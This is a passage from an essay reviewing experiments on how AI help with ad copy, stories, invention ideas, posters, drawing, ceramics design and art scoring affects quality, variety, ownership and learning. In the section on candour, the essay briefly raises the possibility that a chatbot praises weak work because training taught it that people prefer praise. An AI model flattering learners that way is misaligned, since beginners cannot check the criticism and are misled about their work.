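Students at Middlebury chose how to use ChatGPT, but in experiments on advertisements and short stories, researchers have assigned the AI's role at random. Most of these experiments measure only the quality of the finished ad or story, not what its writer can do alone.

### Advertisements judged by clicks

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy with and without a language model. Some used the model as a ghostwriter. Others used it as a "sounding board" for copy they had written themselves, which amounts to AI critique. Chen and Chan measured each ad's quality by the clicks it drew on major social media platforms. This is a tougher test than most studies in this field use, because people scrolling past an ad aren't grading it against a marking scheme.

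The sounding board improved the non-experts' ads. The ghostwriter brought no significant benefit, and it made the experts' ads worse.

Chen and Chan analysed the texts and attribute the harm to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from whatever one sees first. An expert given a competent draft will edit it and stay close to it, even if they would have written something better from scratch. A non-expert presumably loses less, since the ad they would have written alone was weaker. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised the AI's role, not the anchoring itself.

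When non-experts used the AI as a sounding board, their ad copy came closer in meaning to the experts' copy. They may have learned what a good ad contains, or they may have just followed the feedback. Asking them to write a second ad without the AI would have helped show which.

### Three ways to share the work on a story

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students each write a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second day, the students wrote a new story with ChatGPT under one of three randomly assigned arrangements.

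- Human Confirmation. ChatGPT came up with the idea, outlined the story, drafted it and edited it. The student could only accept or reject the results, and had instructions not to contribute ideas.
- Human Creativity. The student thought of the idea and wrote the outline alone. ChatGPT then drafted and edited.
- Copilot. The student and ChatGPT worked together from the first idea to the last edit.

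Two classmates and two outside raters scored each story from 1 to 7. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Hosanagar and Ahn reported that stories students had only approved scored 0.34 points lower than stories in the Human Creativity group and 0.32 points lower than stories in the Copilot group. Both gaps are about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings.

The published version instead compares how much each student's score changed between the two days, which accounts for how well they wrote unaided. The approve-only group's change was 0.43 points lower than the Copilot group's (p = 0.007) and 0.27 points lower than the Human Creativity group's, but the second difference was not significant (p = 0.079). The evidence for staying involved throughout is therefore stronger than the evidence for planning the story and leaving the rest to the AI, though the Copilot and Human Creativity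 groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Raters also found the approved stories less interesting than the same students' unaided ones (4.72 against 4.96). As with the advertisements, the drop was largest for the more skilled writers. Approving the AI's work narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers only because the strong writers did worse.

All three groups took about the same time, including the students who did their own planning. Many of those who only approved felt detached from the result. One said they felt "super removed from the content of the story" and were "far from proud of" the final product. Students in the other two groups were more satisfied and felt more strongly that the story was theirs.

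This experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, the same old model that commented on the German essays. A current model would probably write a better story with no human ideas, so the gap in quality may have closed or reversed. It seems less likely that a better model would make students proud of a story they only approved.

### Stories that resemble one another

The worry that AI makes stories alike goes back to *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). In that study, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with access to up to five story ideas from a language model. Raters preferred the stories written with access to AI ideas, but those stories were more similar to one another. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, by Doshi, Hauser and co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the same pattern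 in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

Hosanagar and Ahn found that their students' stories grew more alike as the AI did more of the work. Researchers measure this similarity with software that turns each story into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the lists. A score of 1 means that two stories have the same meaning by this measure.

| Who did what | Average similarity between stories |
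|---|---|
| Student wrote alone | 0.647 |
| Student planned, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| AI planned and wrote, student approved | 0.779 |

Having the AI write the sentences raised similarity by 0.063, and having it plan the story as well raised it by a further 0.069. The AI's ideas and its prose therefore seem to contribute about equally to the similarity. This also explains why the Copilot stories, which included the students' own sentences, were more alike than stories ChatGPT drafted from the students' plans.

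Young adult fiction was the most common genre among the unaided stories. It declined sharply in stories written with AI, while fantasy, crime and science fiction increased. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that the AI moved students away from their own experience, but all in similar directions.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants, covering a wider range of tasks, and found that the ideas of people working with AI were much less varied than those of people working without it (g = −0.86).

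Readers have more reason than beginners to mind if a thousand stories are alike, while beginners have more reason to care whether they can still develop their own style. Editing an AI draft seems a poor way to do that. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like them. The editing moved the texts towards each person's own style (g = 0.55), but they remained far closer to the AI's style than to the writer's (g = 1.43), as anchoring would predict.

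The participants nevertheless thought the edited texts represented them as well as what they had written alone. Software measured the style, and it may not have captured what people mean by "sounding like me". But if the measurements are roughly right, the writers misjudged their own work, and a beginner with a less established style would probably find the difference harder to notice.

### Questions, suggestions and rewrites

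Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several of the kinds of response a chatbot could give to the Denise passage, but for inventions rather than fiction. In their first experiment, 486 people in the UK proposed new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Three of the groups wrote down their own idea and then worked on it with GPT-4.1.

For one group, the AI rewrote the idea. For the second, it suggested alternative ideas and then ways to develop the chosen one. For the third, it supplied facts and analogies to start people thinking, then asked questions about the idea they chose. A fourth group could use an ordinary chatbot however they liked, and a fifth had no AI. Four people who worked on innovation at a car manufacturer rated the results.

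| What the AI did | Quality of idea | Variety of ideas in the group | Sense of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only rewriting by the AI (d = 0.55) and questions from it (d = 0.36) produced significantly better ideas than working without AI. Questions gave most of the benefit of a rewrite without making people's ideas alike, but they took as much mental effort as working alone.

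Maier's team also read 20 conversations from each type of AI help. When the AI rewrote people's ideas, 90% of them accepted its version without developing it further. When it asked questions, people did much of the development themselves. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras can work in low light and infrared, the person changed the idea to spotting threats for personal security.

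In the second experiment, 640 people invented products for university students that would cost less than £40. Questions (d = 0.49) and one-shot rewriting (d = 0.50) again beat working without AI, and suggestions again did not (d = 0.04). This time suggestions kept ideas more varied than rewriting did. That difference wasn't clear in the first experiment, so the effect of suggestions on variety probably depends on the task.

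People often ask chatbots for suggestions, so it is a little discouraging that the suggestions did poorly. Maier and colleagues think a fully worked-out suggestion leaves people nothing to imagine, while an open question leaves them room. But the AI was proposing alternative ideas rather than pointing out faults in a draft, so the result is weak evidence about criticism of a story.

### Whose story it is

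In Maier's first experiment, people who answered questions felt more ownership of their idea than people whose idea the AI rewrote, but less than people who had no AI. Research on writing has found similar results. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which people felt less ownership when the AI acted as writer than as editor. In another, on postcards, people whose whole message came from the AI did not feel that it was theirs, but did not name the AI as its author either.

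Even AI suggestions lowered writers' sense of ownership in the experiment in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026). Two kinds of suggestion reduced it by 1.03 and 0.85 points compared with writing alone, and personalising the suggestions restored 0.43 points.

The form of the comments matters too. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary chat window with comments attached to specific words, like a human editor's margin notes. Writers with the attached comments made more targeted changes and felt more control and ownership, but they also reported more effort. A chat window often returns a whole rewritten passage, which is easy to paste in without reading closely.

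For *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 professional and amateur writers and identified three reasons writers feel a text is their own: its style, its ideas and the effort they put into it. A student who plans a story and has ChatGPT draft it keeps the ideas but gives up much of the style and effort. Students keep more of all three when they write the draft themselves and ask ChatGPT for comments.

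Feeling ownership of a piece of writing is different from having skill, and the feeling can mislead, as the edited wedding vows suggest. It may still help learning indirectly, because people who are proud of a story seem more likely to write another. These experiments were too short to show whether they do.

### Practising with AI, then working alone

A few creativity experiments did take the AI away. None used stories, so they test only parts of the skill, such as having original ideas.

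In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues asked 460 people for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers, with two minutes for each object. During three rounds of practice, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, a second saw seven strategies for finding ideas, based on a standard brainstorming technique, and a third had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute, which was meant to clear their minds, and thought of uses for a new object without help. Software trained on human ratings scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

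During practice, neither kind of help made people significantly more original. The AI's ideas averaged 3.25, nearly half a point more than the ideas of the people who saw them, so most people can't have been copying. When people worked alone, those who had seen strategies were less original than those who had never had help (p = 0.009), and the ideas each of them produced were more alike. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ detectably from the group without help.

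The second experiment gave 640 people puzzles that asked for one word that goes with three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". During practice, GPT-4o either told people the answer or gave them guidance, mainly words associated with each clue. On two later puzzles without AI, the guidance group's accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of people who had practised alone (plausible range 2.7 to 18.6). People who had been given answers did not do significantly worse than those who had practised alone. The analysis seems to treat each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the range somewhat too narrow, but a corrected range would probably still exclude zero.

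In both experiments, the coach did more harm than the ghostwriter. Fan describes the opposite pattern in Liu's experiments, where the later harm fell mainly on people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

But Kumar's coach wasn't a critic, because GPT-4o produced its guidance without seeing anything the person had written. People had to read the guidance within the time limit, and nobody learned which of their answers were right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance was longer than the answers, and that fatigue could have lowered the coached groups' scores. Still, the experiments show that a hint is not always better for a learner than an answer, and that general advice given before someone has tried anything can hinder them.

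*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines longer use. Every day for a week, 61 students came to a laboratory to think of uses for objects and solve product problems, such as finding new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 used GPT-4 and 30 did not. Everyone worked alone again on day 7, and on day 30 they thought of uses for one more object, a sponge.

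The ChatGPT group was well ahead while it had ChatGPT. By day 6 its novelty score on the first kind of task was 39.8, against 14.8 for the others. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives a temporary lift but "boxes human creative capability in the long run". Their scores support the temporary lift but not the long-run harm, because the former ChatGPT users did not do significantly worse alone on any measure. In the paper's detailed results, they scored higher on the novelty of their ideas on day 30 (p = 0.038) and on the usefulness of their product solutions on day 7 (p = 0.021), although the paper's text reports no significant differences. These leads are not good evidence of learning, because the group had also scored slightly higher on the first day,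 before anyone used ChatGPT. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more.

The evidence for lasting harm is how similar the ideas were within each group. On the first day, the two groups' ideas were about equally alike (0.35 and 0.36), but on day 30 the former ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike than the others' (0.39 against 0.33). This gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, though the students had spent more than three weeks away from the experiment, which suggests that some of it is noise or depends on the object. If the effect is real, it is the clearest sign that the students kept anything from their five days with ChatGPT. They may have picked up the same stock of ideas from it.

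Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, came closer to testing AI critique. They had 196 university students improve a product. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT freely, and some were guided to produce their own ideas first and then use ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Afterwards, all the students invented a product alone.

Students who used ChatGPT freely had the most creative solutions to the first task, mostly because they told it to produce them. When they worked alone on the second task, they did no better than students who had never used it. The guided group had no advantage on the first task but did better than both other groups on the second. Ates found similar results with a different kind of work. Unlike Ates, Wong and Qiu also had a group that worked without any help, so their experiment suggests that thinking first and then using AI can work better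 than practising alone. But with about 65 students in each group, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment by a different team, found protection from harm but no clear gain. It randomly assigned 900 adults to write an argumentative essay in one of three ways and analysed 659 of them. One group had to submit a position and outline before the AI panel opened, then compare its own points with the AI's and rewrite the text in its own words. Another was told to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes. The third had no AI. Within about 20 minutes, everyone wrote an essay on a new topic without AI, and two raters who didn't know the groups scored it.

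In the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower on reasoning, on a seven-point scale, than people who had never had AI (d = −0.28). Those who had drafted first did not score lower than the no-AI group. The researchers had removed 69 people from the no-AI group for apparently using AI, which may have left that group with more conscientious writers. The result held when they estimated the missing scores and included all 900 people.

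This looks like the opposite of what happened in the cover letter experiments, where people learned from text the AI had written. But much of the gain there came from layout, while the essay raters judged reasoning, which is harder to pick up from a finished text. Also, both groups in the essay experiment took about 13 minutes on the first essay, but only one spent that time working out an argument, so that group may simply have been warmed up for the second.

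## Poster design, drawing and ceramics

Most of the experiments so far tested writing, where a chatbot can write a sentence the writer might have written. Someone learning to lay out a poster, draw a face or shape a pot has to apply a comment by hand or eye, and the chatbot may have to judge the work from a picture alone.

### Marking the faults on a poster

Li and colleagues built VizCrit, an editor for posters and similar layouts, to study how directly feedback should tell users what to change. It checks each design against four textbook principles: hierarchy (the most important text stands out), alignment (elements line up on shared edges), whitespace (elements have room around them) and unity (the design doesn't mix too many fonts, sizes and colours).

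VizCrit uses fixed rules rather than generative AI. For hierarchy, it sorts text by letter height into two or three groups, labels each as low, medium or high in emphasis, and reports a fault if the high group is empty or contains text that competes with the title. For alignment, it checks whether the text blocks line up on too many different edges. For whitespace, it looks for text too near the edge of the page or other text, and for blocks whose lines vary a lot in length. For unity, it counts fonts, styles, colours and sizes, and reports a fault if there are more than three of any of them. Li's team checked the rules against reference ratings of sample layouts and found 95% agreement on hierarchy but only 70% on unity, or 93% after setting aside ambiguous cases.

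Li's team recruited 36 students at the University of California, San Diego, nearly all with little or no experience of visual design. Each student revised a layout, such as a poster for a beginners' dance workshop, that the researchers had designed to break each principle once. All the students could read short textbook explanations of the principles, and 12 had no other help. Another 12 also saw marks on their own layout that drew attention to a principle, such as shading that showed how strongly each piece of text stood out, but didn't indicate whether anything was wrong. The remaining 12 saw red boxes marking the faults and green arrows proposing a change, such as a bigger title.

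The students took a test before and after the task. They had to name the principle a pair of posters illustrated, and to identify faults at particular places in a design.

| Average for 12 students | Textbook text only | Marks that draw attention | Marks that propose a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults left in the design (0–4) | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Gain in spotting faults on the test (points) | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
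| Students' own creativity rating (0–100) | 65 | 72 | 83 |
| Experts' creativity rating (1–10) | 7.04 | 4.96 | 5.04 |

Students who saw proposed fixes left significantly fewer faults than students who had only the text (p < 0.05). This is not very surprising, because the raters counted violations of the same four principles the software checks.

Students who saw fixes also gave higher creativity ratings than the text-only group (p < 0.01), while the experts' ratings did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that the fixes gave students a false sense of their own creativity. I doubt the data support this, because the students' ratings came from the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work. The groups clearly differed only on enjoyment and on whether the result was worth the effort, and students can enjoy a tool without overrating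 their posters.

The experts rated the text-only designs two points higher out of ten than the others, a difference that deserves attention even though Li's team found it was not significant. The team used a rank-based test. An ordinary analysis of variance on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.045, just inside the usual threshold. In the paper's examples, one text-only poster breached all four principles and scored 9.5 for creativity, while a poster from the group with fixes had no faults and scored 4. The raters co-wrote the paper and there were only 12 posters per group, so the difference could be noise. But it fits the worry that people who satisfy every rule of a rule-based critic end up with tidy, dull work.

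### What 36 people can show

Li and colleagues conclude that proposing fixes "did not hinder learning". They had expected it to, because a student who follows a proposed fix doesn't have to work out what is wrong.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. The students who saw fixes gained 0.71 points more on the test than those who had only the text. Calculations from the published averages and standard deviations show that this result is consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 0.75 points worse to 2.2 points better, which in standard deviations is a range from moderate harm to a very large benefit. With 12 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, and few teaching methods have effects that large.

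Students also took the test at the end of the same 60-to-90-minute session, and it repeated the questions they had already seen. Soderstrom and Bjork point out that performance straight after practice is a poor guide to learning. Li's team similarly expects the benefit of marks that only draw attention to appear over a longer period. Nobody has run that longer trial with VizCrit, so it is not known whether this benefit would appear or whether the short-term results would last.

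### Following the arrows

The session recordings are more informative than the test scores. Students who saw proposed fixes acted at once on 82% of the marks they viewed, compared with 42% for students whose marks only drew attention to parts of the design. The first group reasoned aloud about 15% of the marks, and the second about 34%. One student in the first group enlarged her title as the software suggested, found that the warning was still there, and got ready to enlarge it again without asking whether it needed to be bigger. A student in the second group also enlarged her title, saw that the software still rated its emphasis as medium, and decided she was satisfied.

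Marks that only drew attention also led students to notice things the rules didn't cover. Many saw a large empty area in their layout and thought of adding something there. None of the students given fixes noticed it, because they were busy with the faults in red. In Sadler's terms, the students without fixes were comparing their work with a standard, while those given fixes were mostly acting on someone else's comparison.

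Students who received the fixes still had more to do than a writer who receives a rewrite, because they moved the text themselves. They felt about as strongly as the other groups that the design was their own. Some would have handed the remaining work to the software too. One wanted to click on a principle and have the software apply it, and also asked for a "visual appeal score".

One of the expert designers Li's team interviewed described a sensible compromise, which was to start with neutral feedback, to see whether the student could find the problem, and propose a fix only if the problem persisted. Li and colleagues recommend that software do the same over the course of a project. A beginner could ask a chatbot for roughly the same approach, which is consistent with Ates's finding that students learn more when they judge their own draft first.

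### Copying a picture

VizCrit could check a poster against textbook principles. A drawing from imagination has no such standard, but a copy can be checked against the original, which shows where everything should go. Artists have long practised by copying accomplished works, an exercise known as a master study.

*Computational Scaffolding of Composition, Value, and Color for Disciplined Drawing* (Ma, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents ArtKrit, an add-on for the free painting program Krita that helps people copy reference images. It divides the job into composition (where things go), value (how light or dark each area is) and colour, and offers help before and after each step.

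Suppose an artist is copying a painting of three friends, one of them in the corner with a laptop. She types "person, laptop", and the software finds those objects in the original and draws lines that show how their positions relate. When she asks for feedback on her sketch, the software lays a rough outline of each object over her canvas, which might show her that the seated figure is too large. To judge value (how light or dark each area is), she can view the original blurred and in grey, much as painters squint at a scene. The software then matches the main tones in her copy with those in the original and tells her which to lighten or darken. It compares colours in the same way and might tell her that a dark green is about as vivid as it should be but needs to be closer to cyan.

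ArtKrit uses AI models to find objects in the original so that it can place the lines and outlines. The rest is arithmetic on pixels, and fixed rules turn the differences into advice. Because none of this is generative AI, ArtKrit is evidence about feedback on drawing in general and not about chatbots, which have to judge a picture without knowing what the right answer looks like.

Ma's team ran into over-reliance early on. In a trial with three artists, the team laid exact outlines over the canvas, and one of the less experienced artists traced the buildings. The team replaced the outlines with crude polygons, which show where a shape belongs but not how to draw it. Five intermediate artists later used the new version, and one said the outlines were accurate but "still loose enough" that she had to do the drawing herself.

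Two professional art teachers also critiqued the finished copies before they saw the software. Their comments were largely about composition, value and colour, but they discussed the quality of the strokes, the marks the artist had made and what the artist was trying to do as well. ArtKrit can't comment on the last three.

### Three weeks with ArtKrit

*Artistic Practice Opportunities in CST Evaluations* (2026) follows nine artists who used ArtKrit, a creativity support tool (CST), for three weeks. They had drawn digitally for 4 to 15 years, so they were not beginners. Each week, in small groups on Discord, they voted for a picture and each copied it.

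The artists used the software less over time. The average number of actions fell from 77 in the first week to 31 in the third, and the time from about 2.6 hours to 1.2. The researchers think the artists tried everything at first and then kept the features that suited them. The artists may also have been learning to work without help. But some of the later pictures were simpler, the study ran into the winter holidays, and the novelty may have worn off. The study had no comparison group or drawing test, so it can't separate these explanations.

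The artists tended to ignore advice on colour and accept it on composition and value. "I know what colors I like," one said. They noticed a drawback to accepting advice. One moved a duck to where the software put it, without having to understand where it belonged, and said that this made the exercise "feel like tracing". This is a small example of the guidance hypothesis, because the duck ended up in the right place but the artist hadn't practised placing it.

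Others said the software made them look more closely. One had previously copied pictures "mindlessly" and now noticed how the colours related and how the painter had arranged the scene. The most useful feature was often the simplest, a grid dividing the picture into thirds, which any of them could have drawn by hand in a minute.

They learned partly from each other. One artist began by sampling colours straight from the original, but did it less over time and tried to learn from how the others worked. Another went back to a drawing for three more hours because she didn't want it to look bad next to her friends' versions. Sadler thought that open studios gave art students this kind of advantage, which a beginner alone with a chatbot doesn't have.

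### What beginning artists ask for

Neither ArtKrit study involved complete beginners. For *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 novice artists about the early stages of making a piece, then held workshops with 13 in which participants tried AI prototypes.

The novices wanted criticism early, while a mistake was still easy to fix. One had coloured and shaded an arm before realising that its perspective was "wonky". Another asked friends what was wrong with a picture because she couldn't see for herself that an eye was in the wrong place. This fits Sadler's point that learners can't close a gap they can't see. A third imagined a tool that would watch her paint and comment at the right moment, so that she wouldn't get lost but also wouldn't be led through every step.

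They were more doubtful about generated pictures. One artist had imagined a character with a rounder face than the AI image gave her. The image changed how she pictured the character, and she was sad that she had not drawn her first. Hosanagar and Ahn's students similarly lost some of the variety in their stories. Other artists worried about learning anatomy from images with mistakes.

A finished picture doesn't show how to draw it, so one prototype took a still image and generated a video of the steps that might have led to it. Some participants found the stages useful, for instance in showing how an artist builds up a glossy surface. Others complained that the video revealed the picture piece by piece, more like tracing than drawing. A person usually starts with a loose gesture, builds the main forms, and only then adds shading and detail. Peng's team gathered these opinions from a small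 group and didn't test whether anyone drew better, but the complaints suggest that a convincing video of a drawing being made can still teach the wrong order of work.

One participant said that if she had access to a real person, she would prefer that to an AI critic. Another liked the idea of asking an AI to play a gallery curator or an animator, to get perspectives she couldn't otherwise find.

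### A sketch the teacher can't read

A beginner's first problem in pottery may be getting useful criticism. Students usually sketch a design before they make it, and a teacher can't say much about a sketch that doesn't show what the student has in mind. Kang, Lee and Hong (2025), in *AI-assisted design communication in ceramic-crafts education*, tried using AI to improve the picture of the design and left the criticism to people.

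In one study, researchers further trained Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, on 52,100 photographs of work by 170 Korean ceramic artists, all of whom had consented. Twelve first-year students then designed ceramics for three briefs, two of them for kettles. They spent a week on each of three methods: sketching by hand, generating images from a written description, and generating images from a rough sketch and a written description. The order of the methods varied between students. Two professors critiqued all the designs.

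| How the student showed the design | Share of comments that were detailed | "This design is mine" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sketch | 54% | about 4.1 |
| Words to AI image | 84% | 2.7 |
| Rough sketch and words to AI image | 78% | 4.1 |

The professors made about as many comments on hand sketches as on AI images, but their comments on the AI images were much more specific. On one student's hand sketch, a professor wrote that he didn't understand her intention. On an AI image she had made from a written description, he pointed out that the high spout would mean a lot of tilting and said she should check how the lid fitted the body. Comments on technique rose from about 2.9 per student for sketches to 6.6 for AI images.

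It is less clear whose design the professors were criticising. An image made from words alone contains many decisions the student didn't make, and the high spout may have been one of them. One student kept generating images until she got something close to her idea, and sometimes liked an accidental result better. The students felt that images made from words were much less their own, which suggests they were aware of this. A rough sketch gives the AI a shape to follow, and it drew nearly as much detailed criticism without the loss of ownership, so it looks like the better choice for a beginner.

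Nobody made any of the pots for this study, so it can't show whether better criticism led to better ceramics. It also can't show whether the students became better at designing without the AI's help. Kang's team also reports that students used more technical terms with the AI, but this is partly because the image generator works from words, while drawing by hand doesn't require them. One student did say that she had learned about coloured clay by designing a wave-shaped vase.

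The AI sometimes produced pictures of pots that nobody could make. One student asked for a combination of clays and colours and got a handsome picture of a cup that no current ceramic technique can produce. A beginner can't tell that such a cup is impossible, and the professors thought students should use the tool with a teacher present.

Of the nine instructors who commented on the approach, several had mixed feelings. A sculpture professor thought quick images from many angles could change how she taught form, but that students might lose the understanding of three dimensions they get from sketching. A ceramics professor was less worried, because students keep changing a design while they make it, and working with the clay exposes their mistakes.

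### What a photograph leaves out

If the same ceramics students had sent a chatbot a photograph of a finished kettle, even one that judged photographs perfectly would have missed most of what a pottery teacher uses. Two bowls can look identical in a photograph when one has a thick, heavy base and the other balances well in the hand. A photograph also doesn't show whether the rim feels sharp against the lip or whether the clay was too wet. Kang and colleagues list cross-sections and physical properties among the things their flat images can't represent.

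The deeper difficulty is that a picture shows the result but not its cause. A bowl may crack as it dries because the potter pressed harder with one hand an hour earlier and left the walls uneven. A critic who sees only the crack can list likely causes, but a teacher at the wheel can see the student's hands and put her own over them to show how much pressure to use.

A chatbot's comments on a photograph of a pot give a beginner at most what early experiments on movement skills called knowledge of results, which is information about the outcome of a movement. The comments can tell her that the wall leans, but she has to discover for herself how an upright wall feels as it rises. Similarly, in drawing, ArtKrit can tell an artist that a shadow is too dark but not that she is gripping the pencil too tightly.

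Some researchers have tried to measure hand movements directly. Ma and colleagues mention SketchTivity, a program that gives feedback on the speed and quality of strokes in perspective drawing. Kang and colleagues cite work that used AI to analyse the gestures of expert potters at the wheel. Simulators also let beginners shape a virtual pot with gestures, but Kang's team had trouble finding confirmed cases in which these simulators helped teach ceramics.

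A recording captures much more of a musical performance than a photograph does of a pot. An AI critic could in principle detect every wrong note and late entry. It couldn't detect a violinist's stiff wrist, only the resulting sound, and several different faults can produce much the same sound. A video would add posture and the order of movements, in pottery and drawing as well as in music, but not force or touch. I suspect AI critique will be most useful for the parts of a craft that a photograph or recording captures, such as the proportions of a kettle or the rhythm of a phrase, and least useful for the parts that beginners find hardest to put into words.

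### Criticising a simulated student

Learners can also practise being the critic. Sadler recommended that students assess each other's work, but design students are often reluctant because they fear looking ignorant or upsetting a classmate. In *FEED-O-METER*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave design students an AI classmate to practise critiquing.

The classmate is "Alex", a first-year design student simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alex presents an idea in writing, such as a service to protect children from harmful videos, and the user criticises it in a chat. A language model playing a beginner tends to show far more knowledge than a beginner has, so Lim's team restricted what it could use. The program starts with an empty store of design knowledge. It sorts each of the user's remarks into one of six types, such as a recommendation or a question about reasons, and adds any knowledge or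 advice in the remark to the store. When the user presses a button, the program revises Alex's idea using the stored advice and the conversation. Vague criticism therefore gives the program little to use in the revision.

A display beside the chat scores the criticism on whether it is specific, justified and possible to act on. A cartoon face smiles, droops or looks sceptical in response, and a thought bubble shows what Alex has supposedly understood. If the user keeps making the same sort of remark, the program has Alex respond with a question.

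In the experiment, 24 design students, some of them with more than four years of training, criticised Alex's ideas for 20 minutes with the display and 20 minutes without it. Half of them used the display first. Twelve experienced designers then rated the students' written criticism.

With the display, the students' statements were more specific (4.64 against 4.34 out of 7), better justified (4.73 against 4.42) and easier to act on (4.19 against 3.93). The differences are statistically significant but small (just under 0.2 standard deviations). The analysis seems to count every sentence as a separate case, although the same 24 people wrote them all, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The display had also been scoring the students on these same qualities, and one participant admitted to giving "answers that would earn the score" instead of what Alex needed.

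The students' questions did not improve with the display, and the experts found the sessions as a whole no more helpful (4.47 against 4.38, p = 0.79). Students with the display asked fewer questions (162 against 243) and made fewer negative assessments (58 against 85). Lim's team thinks that the human-like reactions made people hold back. One student thought Alex's first idea was "unrealistic and messed up" but said she softened her criticism to avoid hurting the program's feelings. The simulation therefore reproduced some of the awkwardness it was meant to remove, although other students said they felt freer with Alex than with a classmate.

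After both sessions, the students were more confident on 4 of 13 statements about giving feedback. Their confidence in crafting good questions rose most, from 4.5 to 6.1 out of 7. This seems at odds with the experts' view that the display hadn't improved the students' questions, but the two results come from different comparisons, and no group worked without Alex.

A few students recognised their own habits in Alex's ideas. One noticed that Alex's solutions often had little to do with the problem, and remembered making the same mistake. If that happens regularly, criticising a simulated beginner's ideas could train evaluative judgement in a way that reading a chatbot's comments doesn't, because the learner has to find the fault. Lim and colleagues did not test whether the students' own designs improved. Alex's ideas were also written descriptions, so the students did not practise looking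 at posters or pots.

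## How accurate and how candid AI criticism is

A chatbot that criticises a beginner's work has to be right, whereas one that plays a beginner, as Alex does, only has to be believable. Beginners are badly placed to check the criticism. A novice may cut a story's best line because of a foolish comment that an experienced editor would ignore. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who didn't have to give reasons failed to catch most of the deliberately bad suggestions.

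AI critique can also be too kind. Excessive kindness and inaccuracy are hard for a beginner to tell apart, because a chatbot that praises a weak ending may have missed the fault or may have learned in training that people prefer praise.

### Children's drawings and student paintings

*KidsArtBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can score art, using 1,046 pictures by children aged 5 to 15, mostly from schools in eastern China. Twelve experienced art teachers scored the pictures from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as realism, imagination and how well the lines combine. At least two teachers scored each picture, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The researchers then gave eight openly available models the same marking scheme.

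The study measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the pictures in the same order as the teachers and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The best model averaged 0.49 over the nine criteria and the worst 0.22. The better models reached about 0.65 on realism and richness of colour, but correlations for line combination rarely exceeded 0.28.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the teachers' scores. They had two more teachers score the test pictures to see how closely people agree.

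| Rank correlation with the official scores | Small model, marking scheme only | Same model after training | Better of two teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Colour richness | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Imagination | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Organisation of the picture | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Line combination | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Line texture | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Over all nine criteria, the trained model averaged 0.65 and the two teachers 0.60, but one teacher's scores pulled the teachers' average down. On six of the nine, the better of the two teachers beat the model. The gaps were widest on line combination and organisation, which a drawing teacher would have most to say about. The test used only about 100 pictures, so the narrow gaps mean little.

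The trained model also did worst on pictures by the youngest children. Children in the first three grades made about 60% of the pictures but 88% of those on which the model got more than two criteria wrong. Many of these pictures were schematic, had overlapping objects or used unusual layouts. Adult beginners' drawings can have the same features, but nobody seems to have tested such drawings.

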